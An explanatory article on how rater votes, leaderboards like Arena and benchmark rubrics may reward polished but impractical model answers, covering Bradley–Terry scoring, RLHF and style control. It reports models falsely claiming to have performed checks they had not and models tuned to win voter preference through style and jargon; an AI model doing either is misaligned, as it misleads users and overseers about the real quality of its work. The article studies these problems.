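# Whether human raters and benchmarks reward impressive-sounding but impractical model answers

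## How chat model answers are rated and scored

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer requests in ordinary language. Developers rank these models, and partly train them, using judgements of their answers made by people or other models. Researchers disagree about how much these judgements favour answers that sound learned, thorough or confident over answers that a person could use. Usefulness is hard to judge partly because whoever judges an answer sees very little of the situation it has to fit.

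Suppose the owner of a small café with two staff asks how to stop losing money. One model replies as follows (both replies here are invented):

> Sustainable profitability calls for a holistic view of your margin architecture. Conduct a contribution-margin analysis across the product portfolio, apply menu-engineering principles to rebalance the sales mix, align labour utilisation with demand, and build a loyalty ecosystem that lifts customer lifetime value.

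Another model replies:

> For two weeks, write down what you sell in each hour. If an hour's sales, minus the cost of ingredients, don't cover that hour's wages, stop opening for it. Then work out what the ingredients cost in your five best sellers, and raise the price of any whose ingredients cost more than a third of what you charge.

The first reply contains nothing false. Menu engineering, which means sorting dishes by how well they sell and how much they earn, is a real technique, and a consultant with a month to work on the problem might start there. But the reply doesn't give the owner a first step, and two counter staff are unlikely to build a loyalty ecosystem. It is an impressive-sounding answer, meaning that its vocabulary and confidence suggest more quality than its content has. The second reply does better on practicality, which is whether the person who asked could carry out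 the answer in their circumstances and get the result they wanted. Length, formatting, jargon and tone are surface features, since a writer can change them without changing the content. For example, someone could rewrite the second reply in the language of the first and keep every instruction the same.

A rater, meaning a person who judges model answers, typically sees only the request and the text of the replies. If the owner of a struggling café asks for advice, the rater doesn't see the till receipts, the lease or how many evenings the owner has free, and never learns whether the café survived the year. A rater who prefers a plain reply, such as a suggestion to close for a quiet hour, is also guessing, though from better clues, because closing for an hour won't save the café if the rent is the problem. Even when the rater is the café owner, who knows the circumstances, they usually judge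 the replies straight after reading them, before anyone has tried the advice.

### Four ways of scoring

In an absolute rating, the rater grades each answer on its own, say from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Helpfulness, the usual overall criterion, is how well the rater thinks an answer serves the request. Both café replies might get a 4, because the rater doesn't have to decide which is better.

In a pairwise comparison, the rater reads two answers to the same prompt and must pick the better one or at least declare a tie. People often find this easier than choosing a number, and they don't have to agree on what a 4 means. However, the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of answers, so that eight answers make 28 pairs.

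A rubric is a list of criteria, written in advance, for scoring an answer. For the café, it might include "names a step the owner can take this week" and "needs no more than two staff", which would favor the plain reply, or "covers pricing, staffing, product mix and customer retention", which would favor the learned one. Much of the score therefore depends on who wrote the rubric.

The fourth way replaces the person with an automated judge, a language model that a developer prompts to score or compare answers. It can use any of the formats above. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a version in which the judge takes a request and two responses and returns a 1 or a 0 depending on which it prefers. The evaluator then combines these verdicts into a win rate for each model. Developers can compare thousands of pairs this way without paying human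 raters, but the judge, like a human rater, can't see the café's accounts.

### Who the raters are and how long they take

Some raters are paid annotators, who rate answers to requests that other people wrote. Others are experts recruited for their knowledge of a field. For example, an accountant would notice that "margin architecture" has no settled meaning, and a former café owner would know how little time there is for analysis after closing. The largest public leaderboard relies on its users, who ask their own questions and vote on the replies.

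*Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, a pilot study by Popp, Keck and colleagues, timed four ways of rating the same eight texts. Five people used each format, and all 20 were paid 12 euros an hour. The texts came from four models of the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation, playing a workplace assistant that explains why a company runs listening tests. Raters who graded each text separately on ten criteria, including correctness, completeness and readability, took 26 minutes on average, or a little over three minutes a text. Those who answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" to each criterion took 33 minutes, and those who picked the best and worst of four texts at a time took 38 minutes. Raters who compared the texts in pairs took 61 minutes for 28 pairs, or about two minutes a pair.

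Three of the five people in the pairwise group called the work tedious or exhausting, and some participants began skimming. The averages are rough because each format had only five people. However, careful reading was easier than it might have been, because the researchers sat in the room, the texts all answered one question, and raters could check each answer against the models' source passage on the screen. Raters have no such passage for the café question. In two minutes, a rater can see that the learned reply is fluent and covers many points, but has to imagine a business following it to judge whether it would work.

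Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgements for each pair they tested and took the majority. This removes much of the noise caused by individual carelessness, but it doesn't correct for a preference that all three raters share.

### From choices to scores

Votes on pairs do not by themselves give a ranking, because the models in a large pool meet different opponents, and some meet stronger ones. The usual solution is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. It gives every competitor a single score and ties the difference between two scores to the chance that one competitor beats the other. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

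P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400))

The 10 and the 400 are conventions. The encyclopedia entry *Bradley–Terry model* notes that they make the formula equivalent to the Elo system for rating chess players.

An evaluator looks for the scores that make the raters' votes most probable. With two competitors, this takes only arithmetic. If 64 of 100 raters choose the learned café reply, the odds in its favour are 64 to 36, or about 1.78. The base-10 logarithm of 1.78 is about 0.25, and multiplying that by 400 gives a lead of 100 points. With hundreds of models, a computer fits all the scores together by logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.

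The same calculation can also estimate votes from scores. Arena, a public leaderboard described at the end of this section, multiplies its fitted coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000 to put them in the range of chess ratings. On the text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1,527 points and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 came fifteenth with 1,493. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the 1,000 and leaves a gap of 34 points. Dividing by 400 gives 0.085, and 10 to the power of −0.085 is about 0.82. If voters always chose a winner, Gemini's chance of beating Muse Spark would therefore be 1 / 1.82, or about 55%.

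The rating formula gives the leader, which is 7 points ahead of second place, a 51% chance of beating the second-place model. IBM's small Granite 4.1 8B, much lower in the ranking with 1,305 points, would still win more than one in five matchups against the leader by the same formula. Small gaps like those at the top can also come from chance in the votes, so Arena prints a rank spread beside each model, the range from the best to the worst rank that the statistical uncertainty in all the scores allows. Arena treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap.

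The scoring formula doesn't use voters' reasons. A model gets one win whether the voter liked the sound of "margin architecture" or saw a plan for Monday morning. A score can therefore measure voters' preferences very precisely without showing what they were responding to. Evaluators can recover some of that information by adding terms to the formula. Arena does this with style control, which estimates how models would rank if their answers had equal length and formatting.

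### How a rater's taste becomes a model's habit

Developers use preferences to train models as well as to rank them. They first collect many pairs of answers in which a rater has chosen one and rejected the other. They use these pairs to train a reward model, which takes a request and one answer and returns a number. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the link between these numbers and raters' choices using Bradley–Terry again, this time for individual answers instead of whole models. The probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends on the difference between their rewards. Training adjusts the reward model until the chosen answers tend to get the higher numbers. The developer then has the chat model write new answers, scores each with the reward model, and adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback,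 or RLHF, and it affects answers to many requests that raters never saw. If raters chose the learned café reply slightly more often than the plain one, and did the same with replies about tax and back pain, the reward model could learn to score technical vocabulary more highly. The chat model would then use more of it, even on subjects that no rater had judged. This could happen without the raters intending it or noticing their own preference.

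Developers can also tune a model more directly to voters' preferences. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Arena, and users questioned the result. Arena's statement, which the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, promised to add Meta's public version of the model, and changed its rules. The statement is evidence that Meta aimed to match human preferences, but it does not specify how Meta customised the model.

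### Arena in late 2026

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became a company called LMArena before shortening its name. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced it, describes a free website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The core of the design has not changed. Users decide "which answer best fits your needs", in the words of Arena's *How It Works*, and see the models' names only after voting. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the official rankings, which keeps a brand's reputation out of the score. Users can also choose two named models to compare, but those votes do not count.

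By 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard held 9,241,799 votes on 427 models. It is headed by a question about which model is best at "everyday chat", a category that would suit the café owner's question. Arena voters have an advantage over paid annotators in judging practicality because they often wrote the request themselves and know the situation that prompted it. But nobody supervises them, and the site's description of the voting steps includes no minimum reading time.

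These votes partly depend on things unrelated to the answers. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its one-to-one chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and it has counted the resulting votes since May. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that these votes come from longer and harder prompts, with more coding. It also records that voters favoured the reply on the left and models from the same developer as the earlier part of the conversation. Arena corrected for both biases by adding a term for each to the Bradley–Terry fit. This kind of correction is possible because a reply's position is easy to record, but nobody has an equally simple record of whether a reply sounded more expert than it was.

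Laboratories also use Arena to test models before release. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* let a developer enter an unreleased model under an anonymous label and, after at least 1,000 votes, privately receive the results and conversation data. A developer may test several variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), whose corresponding authors work at the model developer Cohere, argued that such undisclosed testing had distorted the rankings because a handful of companies could try many versions and keep the best score. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that any developer may submit as many variants as capacity allows, that large laboratories submit more because they build more, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025.

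Neither side disputes that developers test variants on voters. Under its current rules, Arena marks a score from before release as preliminary until enough new votes come in, which is a reasonable guard against scores that are high by chance. Developers can still release whichever variant voters liked best, so Arena's voters can influence how a finished model writes even if the developer never trains on their votes.

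Arena is also a business. In September 2025, LMArena launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that analyses its users' feedback for model laboratories and other companies. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that every major laboratory uses the leaderboard and that the service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that the company raised money in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Arena therefore sells to the kind of companies whose models it ranks, and a model's standing with voters has commercial value for both Arena and those companies.

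The company has started to measure things other than votes. In June 2026 it opened Agent Arena, a leaderboard for models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line. Its scores draw on what happens during a session, including whether the user downloads the resulting files, expresses disapproval or has to correct the model. An automated judge reads the session record to assess some of these signals. A download is a closer sign of actual use than a vote. If the café owner asked for a spreadsheet of hourly sales and saved it, that would at least suggest the owner meant to fill it in.

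## Three views of what evaluations reward

If 64 of 100 voters preferred the learned-sounding café reply to the plain one, people who run or study these evaluations would disagree about what the vote meant. Some would say the reply won because of its vocabulary, since few voters had considered whether a café with two staff could use the advice. Others would treat the vote as good evidence that the reply suited the people who asked, perhaps after correcting for its length and formatting. Still others would say the vote couldn't show whether the advice was practical, because none of the voters had seen anyone try it. These views overlap, and Arena has published material that supports each one.

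### Raters reward the surface

Checking an answer usually takes much longer than reading it, and a voter on a free website gains nothing by checking. Surge AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, attacked Arena on these grounds in the post *LMArena is a cancer on AI*. It claimed that voters skim for two seconds and click on their favourite, so a developer can climb the leaderboard with longer answers, bold headings and emojis.

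In one of Surge's examples, a voter chose an answer that treated a 9-inch round cake pan as the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so a baker who trusted the answer could end up with nearly twice as much batter as the pan should hold. Surge attributed the vote to the answer's confident look. In another example, the winning answer misplaced a line that Dorothy says in *The Wizard of Oz*. The voter could have caught the first mistake with a minute of school geometry, but catching the second might have required watching the first half-hour of the film.

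The argument holds without the two-second figure. In July 2026 Arena published an audit of more than two million claims from its users' conversations. Replies on the text leaderboard averaged five claims that voters could check on the web, and 87% of the claims were true. At two minutes per claim, a voter would need 20 minutes to check all ten claims in a pair of such replies. If errors were independent, about half of five-claim replies would contain at least one. Errors probably cluster, so the real share is likely lower, but a voter who never checks will still choose many answers that contain mistakes. Arena concedes that votes may miss factual errors because manual fact-checking is slow.

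Voters who don't check the answers can only choose by what is easy to see. They take length as a sign of effort and headings as a sign of organisation. Fluent, confident prose also tends to feel true because nothing in it prompts doubt. Surge calls this "the aesthetics of competence", and Hosking and colleagues tested a similar idea by varying how assertive answers sounded.

Surge also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. This is weaker evidence than the cake pan example, because a disagreement isn't necessarily a voter's mistake. Careful people often split when two answers are about equally good, and two judges choosing at random would disagree on half the pairs. Voters may also want something other than accuracy. In *LMArena is a cancer on AI*, a Hacker News thread about Surge's post, one commenter noted that Arena asks voters which answer fits their needs, and that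 some may need entertainment or help winning an argument. Surge also has a commercial reason to find fault with free votes. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* lists Surge among companies whose public benchmarks help them sell research, data or evaluation products.

Another commenter in the thread argued that voters needn't be experts as long as each is right more than half the time. This is true if they err independently. With 1,000 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right. But voters who share a liking for confident prose may make the same mistakes, and collecting more votes doesn't correct that. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal found that rankings also become unreliable when apathetic or hostile voters cast only 10% of the votes. Bot detection and limits on repeat voting can stop some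 of the hostile voters, but apathetic voters are hard to tell from interested ones.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, go further and doubt that raters always have a preference to record. They draw on decades of behavioural research showing that survey respondents often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and answer differently when asked again months later. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever comes to mind, which is why "90% survival" and "10% mortality" lead to different choices. A rater who has never run a café probably has no settled opinion about menu engineering. They have to form one in a minute or two, and the most noticeable features of an answer are its vocabulary and structure.

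To test this, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had scored nearly the same exchange twice. In PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with human scores, 136 of 683 such pairs had scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the two exchanges were identical. The researchers attributed 25 of these to the lack of any real preference and 14 to preferences that raters had constructed on the spot. The other four-fifths of the 683 pairs had scores less than 15 points apart, and the researchers expect preferences to be fairly stable when one answer is clearly better.

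In a second dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. The less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent ones, so unstable judgements don't necessarily cancel out. Neither dataset shows whether constructed preferences favour polished answers, as they would have to for the café example to hold.

Their point about the word "helpful" is more directly relevant to practicality. One rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. A rater who always reads it as "informative" would pass every consistency test, but could still give the learned café reply full marks for covering pricing, staffing and loyalty.

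### Preferences are sound evidence

Arena, then called LMArena, argued the opposite. It said that its voters are unpaid, so they vote out of genuine interest. They include experts whom a labelling firm couldn't hire, who judge answers to their own prompts. Voters who are unsure can skip the vote, call a tie or reject both answers. About 70% of each month's prompts are new, so a developer can't prepare answers in advance, and a model "just has to be better, in the eyes of the community".

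On this view, the person who asked is the best judge of what they needed. If the café owner votes for the learned reply because the bank wants a business plan by Friday, an outside critic who calls the reply impractical does so without knowing about the bank's request. Arena similarly says in its FAQ that evaluations should reflect people's lived experience and "not just expert opinion".

Some voters do take care. One commenter on Surge's post described asking about niche subjects they knew well, so that mistakes were easy to spot. Another replied that there was no reason to think such voters were typical. In Latent Space's *LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, an interview with Arena's co-founder Anastasios Angelopoulos, the hosts report that a quarter of users work in software. Those users can probably judge an answer about code, but the figure isn't evidence of who votes on advice for cafés.

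People who trust preferences also argue that favoring detail or structure is not always a bias. A numbered list is easier to follow while working behind a counter, and a longer answer may include the warning that prevents an expensive mistake. Arena wrote in its July announcement that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do" because chat models are meant to communicate well.

Where a taste for length or formatting does distort the ranking, Arena relies on style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explained the method in August 2024. For each battle they recorded how the two answers differed in length and in their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. They then gave each of these features its own score in the Bradley–Terry fit, alongside the models' scores. For length, they used

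(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

This makes a gap of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models process) count as 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500. Length mattered far more than the other features. After the correction, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* from Scale AI, which sells training data, also examines how style control affects the company's own preference leaderboard.

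Li and colleagues acknowledged the method's main weakness. Longer answers may be better, for instance because they show the reasoning behind a solution, and correcting for length then removes some of that quality. The four original features also leave out jargon and confidence, so the learned-sounding café reply would still benefit from its vocabulary.

Surge dismisses such corrections as an attempt to build a rigorous evaluation from bad votes. Arena, however, trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to estimate scores for models released later. The resulting ranking had a correlation of more than 0.98 with the ranking from live votes, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Pooled votes are therefore far from random, but a widespread and lasting preference for confident answers could also produce this result.

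Arena's closest reply to the charge that voters reward errors is the factuality ranking it launched with the July audit, though it didn't mention Surge in the announcement. For a sample of battles, search agents estimate how likely each checkable claim is to be true, and the answer with the higher average wins the factual comparison. Arena then combines these results with the votes, giving factuality a weight of 25%. It found only a weak link between a model's factuality and its score with voters, and it acknowledged that a long answer full of facts may win by seeming comprehensive while adding errors. In doing so, Arena conceded much of what Surge said about accuracy. The new ranking is off by default.

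Fact checks would do little for the café owner, because a search agent couldn't verify advice like "build a loyalty ecosystem" or "stop opening for it". When neither answer makes a checkable claim, Arena leaves the battle out of the factual comparison and counts only the vote.

### Only use can show practicality

Suppose two café owners send identical requests and get the same two replies, one advising them to close during quiet hours and the other to renegotiate the lease. The first owner is losing money on quiet hours and the second on rent. A rater who sees only the text can't tell the two cases apart, so they will choose the same reply for both and be wrong about one café, however carefully they read. If 60% of such cafés are losing money on quiet hours, no rater can pick the right reply more than 60% of the time from the text alone.

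Café owners who vote on answers to their own requests know which café the advice is for, but they still can't foresee its result. Raising the price of a popular sandwich might save the business or drive away regular customers, and the owner can't learn which by rereading the answer.

Researchers have acted on this argument. Si and colleagues had people carry out research ideas that reviewers had already scored, and Liang and colleagues studied hindsight feedback, which raters give once they know what an answer led to. Individual users sometimes informally compare ratings with results. The Decoder reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy grew suspicious of Arena's rankings when a model near the top did worse in his own use. This is one expert's experience with his own tasks, and he may have wanted different things than most voters did.

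Readers cannot detect some faults from the text of an answer alone. In October 2026, Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions of real tasks and found that even leading models sometimes claimed to have performed checks that they had not. A claim such as "I have tested this" probably makes an answer more attractive even when it is false.

Arena has also begun to evaluate software by having AI agents use it, a method it calls Interaction-as-a-Judge in research from November 2026. Arena reports that the method raised results from 55.4% to 75.5% when models used extra computation on a task, and that a model trained only on rewards from such interaction gained 50 Arena points. Under the usual formula, a model with that gain would win about 57% of votes against its earlier version. For these applications, judging by use and judging by preference seem to have been consistent.

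Voters' preferences may match correctness most closely when voters can see the result. *Computer Agent Arena*, a study of AI agents that operate a computer, analyzed 2,201 votes and found that the main influence on people's preferences was whether the agent had done the task correctly. Defenders of voting can cite this as evidence that people reward what works. Critics can point out that a voter who watches an agent fill in a spreadsheet has much more evidence to judge by than one who reads advice on how to do it.

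The claim that no reading can establish practicality is too strong if taken literally. A more defensible version is that reading can rule out some impractical answers but can seldom confirm that the rest will work. A cook can see that a recipe has no oven temperature, and anyone who works out the areas can reject the cake pan answer without baking anything. Trying the advice is also an imperfect test. A café may recover because a rival closed, so an evaluator would have to follow many owners for months to learn much about one piece of advice.

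### One pair of answers under each view

A small invented model shows how these positions differ. It compares a polished answer that has a practical fault with a plain answer that doesn't. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula again, with e in place of 10 and no division by 400, so if the plain answer leads by d, its chance of winning a vote is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Polish raises the polished answer's score by 0.4 with every rater. The fault lowers that score by 1.0, but only with raters who notice it. Among those raters, the plain answer leads by 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 and wins about 65% of votes. Among the others, it trails by 0.4 and wins about 40%. If 30% of raters notice the fault, the plain answer's overall share is 0.3 × 65% + 0.7 × 40%, or about 47%. If 80% notice, it wins about 60%. The plain answer wins half the votes when about 40% of raters notice the fault.

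The last column below shows what would happen if a statistician could remove the effect of polish completely.

| Raters who notice the fault | Plain answer's share, polish worth 0.4 | Plain answer's share, polish removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 50% |
| 30% | 47% | 57% |
| 80% | 60% | 68% |
| 100% | 65% | 73% |

If every battle between two models looked like this one, the plain model would score about 18 Arena points below its rival when 30% of voters noticed the fault, and about 68 points above it when 80% did. That 86-point difference is two and a half times the gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026.

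Surge would put the noticing rate low and the weight of polish high, perhaps well above 0.4. Arena expects people who ask their own questions to notice more faults, and it can correct for some of the effect of polish. It would also argue that part of the 0.4 is a fair reward for an answer that is easier to follow. By this arithmetic, Surge is only partly right that corrections can't repair careless votes. With the effect of polish removed, the plain answer wins even if only 30% of raters notice the fault in the polished one. If nobody notices it, the answers tie, because the votes contain no information about the fault.

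People who trust only evidence from actual use would say that the noticing rate has a limit. If half of all practical faults can't be detected from the text, even perfectly careful readers will notice only half of them on average, and the plain answer's share in the middle column won't rise above about 52%. More time, better pay or greater expertise could help raters reach that limit, but to exceed it they would also have to learn something about the asker's circumstances or what happened next.

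The model leaves out at least one case, where a rater notices a fault but doesn't mind it. For example, an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" might see that two staff could never run a loyalty scheme and still prefer the reply that mentions one.

The dispute therefore depends on several questions of fact. Do evaluators' criteria cover practical faults at all? How much do length, vocabulary and confidence add to an answer's score when its content stays the same? How often do raters notice that something wouldn't work? Do automated judges give polish more weight than people do? Do people get better results when they act on highly rated answers than when they act on lower-rated ones? Does training a model on these judgements remove its faults or make them harder to notice? And how far can better instructions, formats or rubrics change any of this?

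## How scoring criteria separate helpfulness, insight and practicality

Some evaluators score answers for practicality, though not always under that name. In *DeepResearchGym*, Ning, Coelho and colleagues (2025) instruct an automated judge of research reports that "practical applicability is paramount". But they call the resulting score insightfulness, and in the body of the paper they describe it as analytical nuance and depth of reasoning. Anyone who read only the results wouldn't know that impractical advice could lower a score.

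### From one score to twelve skills

When Google evaluated its dialogue model LaMDA in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, raters judged how interesting each reply was separately from whether it was helpful. Insightful remarks counted as interesting. For example, an explanation of why restaurants leave currency signs off their menus might interest a café owner without helping them work out how to pay next month's rent.

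Other evaluators combine all the criteria into one overall score. The judge prompt for MT-Bench, a 2023 test of chat models, lists depth, creativity and level of detail alongside helpfulness and accuracy as factors in that score. A judge could credit the learned café reply for depth and the plain one for helpfulness, and the two scores would not show which quality had counted.

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2023) argued in *FLASK* that a single score hides what a model is good at, so they defined twelve skills and described what earns each score from 1 to 5. Insightfulness means developing creative perspectives on an instruction or interpretations of it. Completeness means giving information in depth and breadth, and comprehension means understanding both the stated and the implied purpose of a request. The list also includes factuality, conciseness and readability, but not practicality. Comprehension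 comes closest, since the café owner's implied purpose is to stay in business, but a model can understand that purpose and still suggest something two people can't do.

For each of their 1,740 test instructions, Ye and colleagues score answers only on the three skills that GPT-4 judged most important. An answer therefore receives an insight score only if GPT-4 thought the request called for insight. This method requires deciding what a request needs before reading any answers to it.

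To see whether separate scores were more reliable, the researchers had ten people score answers from four models to 200 of the instructions, and compared their scores with GPT-4's. The correlation was 0.67 when GPT-4 gave one overall score and 0.73 when it scored each skill. The comparison is slightly biased towards separate scores, because the researchers reused the overall score for every skill, so it couldn't vary between skills as people's scores did. Removing the descriptions of each score level lowered the correlation from 0.73 to 0.70. Removing the reference answer, a good answer that GPT-4 could compare against, lowered it to 0.57. GPT-4 apparently depended more on the reference answer than on carefully worded criteria, and a question about one particular café wouldn't have a reference answer.

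### The practicality clause in DeepResearchGym

Ning and colleagues tested seven AI search systems on 1,000 questions from Bing's search logs. Most of the seven were deep research systems, which search the web, read what they find and write a report. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the results and rated their insightfulness from 0 to 10. Under the first part of its prompt, excellent reports go beyond common knowledge by offering original synthesis, pointing out less obvious connections or reframing the topic in a "thought-provoking way", which is what most people would mean by insight.

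The second part covers advice, which must be concrete, actionable and "grounded in practical reality". Strong recommendations should include real examples of who tried something similar, what they did and what happened. Suggestions that are vague, overly idealistic or "non-operational" can't score above 8.

Without the second part, a judge could give full marks to a report that takes a fresh view of a problem but gives useless advice about it. The researchers print in full a report on why used car prices had risen, and its advice seems to be the kind they had in mind. After a detailed account of tariffs and supply shortages, it recommends "informed strategies, including diversifying sourcing channels and exploring financing options". Earlier, the report gives interest rates of nearly 15% on used car loans. A buyer facing that rate would want to know whether to wait, borrow elsewhere or buy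 an older car, and the closing advice doesn't help with any of those decisions.

But the clause is weaker than its wording suggests. The same prompt reserves scores of 8 and above for "outstanding answers", so a report with vague advice can still receive an outstanding score. The cap affects only reports that would otherwise get a 9 or a 10. Below that level, the judge decides how many points to deduct for vague advice.

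The clause also applies only when a report makes recommendations. The paper's sample questions include "Why is there a chip shortage" and "Does religion cause war", which a good report could answer without recommending anything. A system could avoid the penalty by never giving advice.

Perplexity's system averaged 89 out of 100 for insight, or 8.9 on the judge's scale. Because no report can score above 10, at least 46% of its reports must have scored 9 or 10. Either those reports contained no vague suggestions or the judge didn't enforce the cap. Ning and colleagues had also told the judge not to be generous, but the 8.9 average suggests this instruction had limited effect.

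It is also unclear how much the insight score measures that other scores miss. Ning and colleagues separately calculated coverage, the share of key points from web pages searchers had clicked on that a report included. When the seven systems used their usual commercial search tools, they ranked in the same order on insight as on coverage. The clarity ranking was also the same, except that two systems with nearly equal scores swapped places. This could be because the systems varied widely in quality and two were designed to give short answers, so almost any sensible measure would have ranked them alike. Still, the rankings give no reason to think that a system with a high insight score gives more practical advice than its coverage would suggest.

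Ning and colleagues compared the judge's scores with human preferences, but this check didn't cover practicality either. Seven of the paper's own authors compared pairs of reports for 210 questions and chose the better one for "overall informativeness, coherence, and factual accuracy". The judge's insight scores agreed closely with their choices, at 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good evidence that the insight score predicts which report these readers preferred, but little evidence about whether the advice would have worked, because the instructions for choosing didn't mention that.

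Yamada, Ikeda and colleagues (2025), in *An Open and Reproducible Deep Research Agent for Long-Form Question Answering*, reused the insight prompt almost word for word, including the cap. They trained a model to produce answers that scored well on insight, clarity and factuality. On 100 new questions, its average insight score rose from 6.52 to 7.50. Both averages are below 8, so the cap would have made no difference to a typical answer.

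The improvement doesn't show what the practicality clause contributed, because the judge used the same clause before and after training. Measuring its effect would require scoring the same reports with and without the sentences about practical advice. Neither team says it did this. The most informative reports would be those with original analysis but poor recommendations, since a clause that works should lower their scores and leave other reports' scores roughly unchanged.

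### Insight as a match with known findings

Benchmarks for data analysis use the word "insight" in a narrower sense. In *InsightEval*, Zhu, Song and colleagues (2025) give a model a table of business data and a goal, then compare its findings with a list of ten reference insights. One table contains 500 simulated IT support tickets, and the goal is to find anyone who keeps filing more of them. One reference insight is that an employee called David Loo has filed far more tickets than anyone else. Few people would call this finding thought-provoking, but a support manager could quickly verify it and talk to him.

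For each reference insight, the evaluator finds the closest match among the model's insights, and the average of these matches shows how much of the reference list the model found. The evaluator then finds the closest reference for each of the model's insights, which lowers the score of a model that pads a few good findings with irrelevant ones. The final score combines the two averages, so sounding profound helps little unless the insights match those on the list.

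The scores therefore depend heavily on the quality of the list. Zhu and colleagues call the benchmark "expert-curated", but experts didn't write most of it from scratch. OpenAI's o3-mini helped to generate the questions, answers and insights, building on an older benchmark, and people checked the results. In a later quality review, human experts judged 92% of the insights to be logical and relevant to the goal. Some problems remain. In the support ticket example, one reference insight puts most of David Loo's tickets in the network category, while another cites his tickets as a reason to improve software services. A model that sensibly recommended looking at his network connection would match only the first.

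Scoring against a fixed list also penalises correct findings that nobody had thought of. Zhu and colleagues deal with this by showing unmatched insights to three language models and accepting those that at least two judge correct. If a model produces 12 insights, of which eight match the list and two more pass this second check, its novelty score is ten out of 12, or 83%. This score is closer to a measure of correctness than of originality, because the eight matches also count towards it and a model that only reproduced the list would score 100%.

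This benchmark addresses practicality more explicitly than FLASK does. One of its six types of insight, prescriptive, recommends specific actions. The systems Zhu and colleagues tested did relatively well on this type, and they concluded that the systems were comparatively good at practical recommendations. However, the score measures how closely a recommendation resembles the reference one, and nobody carried out either. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that users differ in which insights they consider valuable and actionable, and that many useful insights depend on knowledge that isn't in the table. If models tend to give every company similar advice, one model's recommendation could match a reference that another model had drafted, even if it didn't suit the company.

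### Strategy advice that ignores the company

Angelo Romasanta, Llewellyn Thomas and Natalia Levina tested whether models give similar advice to different companies, and published the results in *Harvard Business Review* in March 2026. They called what they found "trendslop". In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Levina defines the term as AI's tendency to choose "buzzy ideas over reasoned solutions".

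The researchers ran 15,000 simulations in which seven leading models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, chose between two strategies for a company (Rogelberg, 2026, *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*). University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* lists the seven choices the models faced. One was whether to stand out with a distinctive product or compete on low cost, and another was whether to automate employees' work or use technology to assist them. If the researchers spread the simulations evenly, each model faced each choice about 300 times.

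The researchers varied the type of company, using a start-up or a conglomerate, for example, and the wording of the prompt. Some prompts asked an open question, and others told the model to weigh the pros and cons. If the models had been responding to each company's situation, their recommendations should have varied with it, but on most choices they varied little. Nearly all the models told companies to differentiate themselves instead of competing on cost, to assist workers instead of replacing them, and to plan for the long term. The models disagreed noticeably on only one choice, whether to explore new opportunities or make better use of existing strengths. Detailed descriptions of the company reduced the bias "only modestly", according to the University of Duisburg-Essen summary.

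The researchers attribute this to the models' training text, in which words like "differentiation" and "augmentation" have pleasant associations and "commodification" doesn't. Each favoured strategy makes sense for some companies. But a wholesaler of screws, whose customers buy whatever is cheapest, may waste its money on a distinctive brand, and a firm with eight weeks of cash left needs to survive before it can plan for the next ten years. Such advice is impractical because it doesn't suit the company, even when it is clear and feasible.

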